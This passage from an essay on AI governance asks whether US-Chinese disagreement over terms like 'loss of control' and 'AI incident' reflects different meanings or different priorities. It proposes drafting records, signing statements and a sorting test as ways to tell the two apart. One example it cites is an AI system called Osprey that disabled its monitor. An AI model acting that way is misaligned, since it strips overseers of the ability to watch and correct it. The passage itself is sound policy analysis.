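Drafting records would be the most direct evidence, ideally showing that one delegation objected to the meaning of a precise draft and then accepted a looser version. The change at Bletchley from "loss of control risks" to "issues of control" fits this pattern, but without the drafts in between, an editor's preference for a milder sentence could also explain it.

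Cafiero proposes in *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* that international organisations publish agendas, minutes and marked-up drafts within six to twelve months after talks end, unless there is a specific security reason to wait longer. These records would help a great deal, but diplomats who agree on an ambiguous phrase in informal conversation may not write down why.

Governments can also explain at the signing how they understand a term. If the United States said that "AI incident" meant only systems acting on their own, and China said that it also meant terrorists learning to make weapons, both would sign knowing that they disagreed. The two names for the American and Chinese dialogue look a little like such a disagreement, but they seem to refer to the same technology. Public statements are also partly meant for voters and officials at home, so they may exaggerate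 or hide a difference.

If neither side noticed the ambiguity, no draft or statement would mention it. It could still have made the signatures possible, since the parties might have quarrelled if they had noticed. Only later conduct would reveal it, for instance if one government protested that it had not received a call and the other was sincerely surprised that one was expected.

Conduct is difficult to interpret long after signing. A government that fails to report an incident in 2030 may have new leaders or something new to hide, and may claim that it never understood the text to cover it. What the government told its own officials soon after signing would be better evidence, especially if it gave them written instructions on when to call.

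### The same meaning with different priorities

People on opposing sides may also agree on what the term means but disagree about how much the danger matters. Two people who share a kitchen can agree on what "clean" means and still argue about the washing-up because only one of them minds a dirty kitchen. They will argue as often as people who disagree about whether "clean" includes the oven, but a definition would help only with the disagreement about the oven.

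The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that a government may refuse a precise text. One government refuses because it rejects the meaning. Another accepts the meaning but refuses because a precise text would create duties that it doesn't want. A record of an objection is therefore not enough without the reason for it. Some other tests would separate the explanations better:

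| Test | If the governments mean different things | If they only have different priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a precise definition with no duties attached | At least one objects | Both can accept it |
| Offer a precise duty that never mentions loss of control | Both may accept it | The less worried government objects to the cost |
| Ask each side separately which events count as loss of control | They choose different events | They choose the same events but rank them differently |
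| Wait for an incident that one side does not report | It says that the text never covered such an event | It admits that the text covered the event and gives another excuse |

Governments could do the sorting test before they sign anything, and it would cost almost nothing. Each side would mark which of the four Osprey examples it considered a loss of control, then say how much it would spend to prevent each. If the Chinese officials marked the fake vaccine laboratory and the Americans did not, the two sides would mean different things by the term. If both marked only the Osprey that disabled its monitor, but the Americans would spend a hundred times as much to prevent it, they would agree on the meaning but have different priorities. Officials might give tactical answers, so it would be sensible to try the test first with experts who do not speak for their governments, though those experts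 might agree with one another more than their governments do.

The better starting assumption is that rivals have different priorities, because they often agree on what a danger is but disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing it. This fits the American account of the 2024 Geneva talks, in which Chinese officials seem to have understood the risk but thought it remote.

But different priorities cannot explain why China's technical committee applied the word *shīkòng* to weapons knowledge. The difference, at least on paper, is in what the word covers. Two governments can agree on a term's core meaning and still disagree about which other cases it covers. An agreement between them might work for years because every incident fit the core meaning, then fail at the first one that did not.

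If governments misunderstand each other, they need a glossary, which their experts could probably write in a few weeks. But if they have different priorities, they need to bargain, perhaps over chips or inspections, because a glossary would only describe more clearly something that one of them is unwilling to make sacrifices for.
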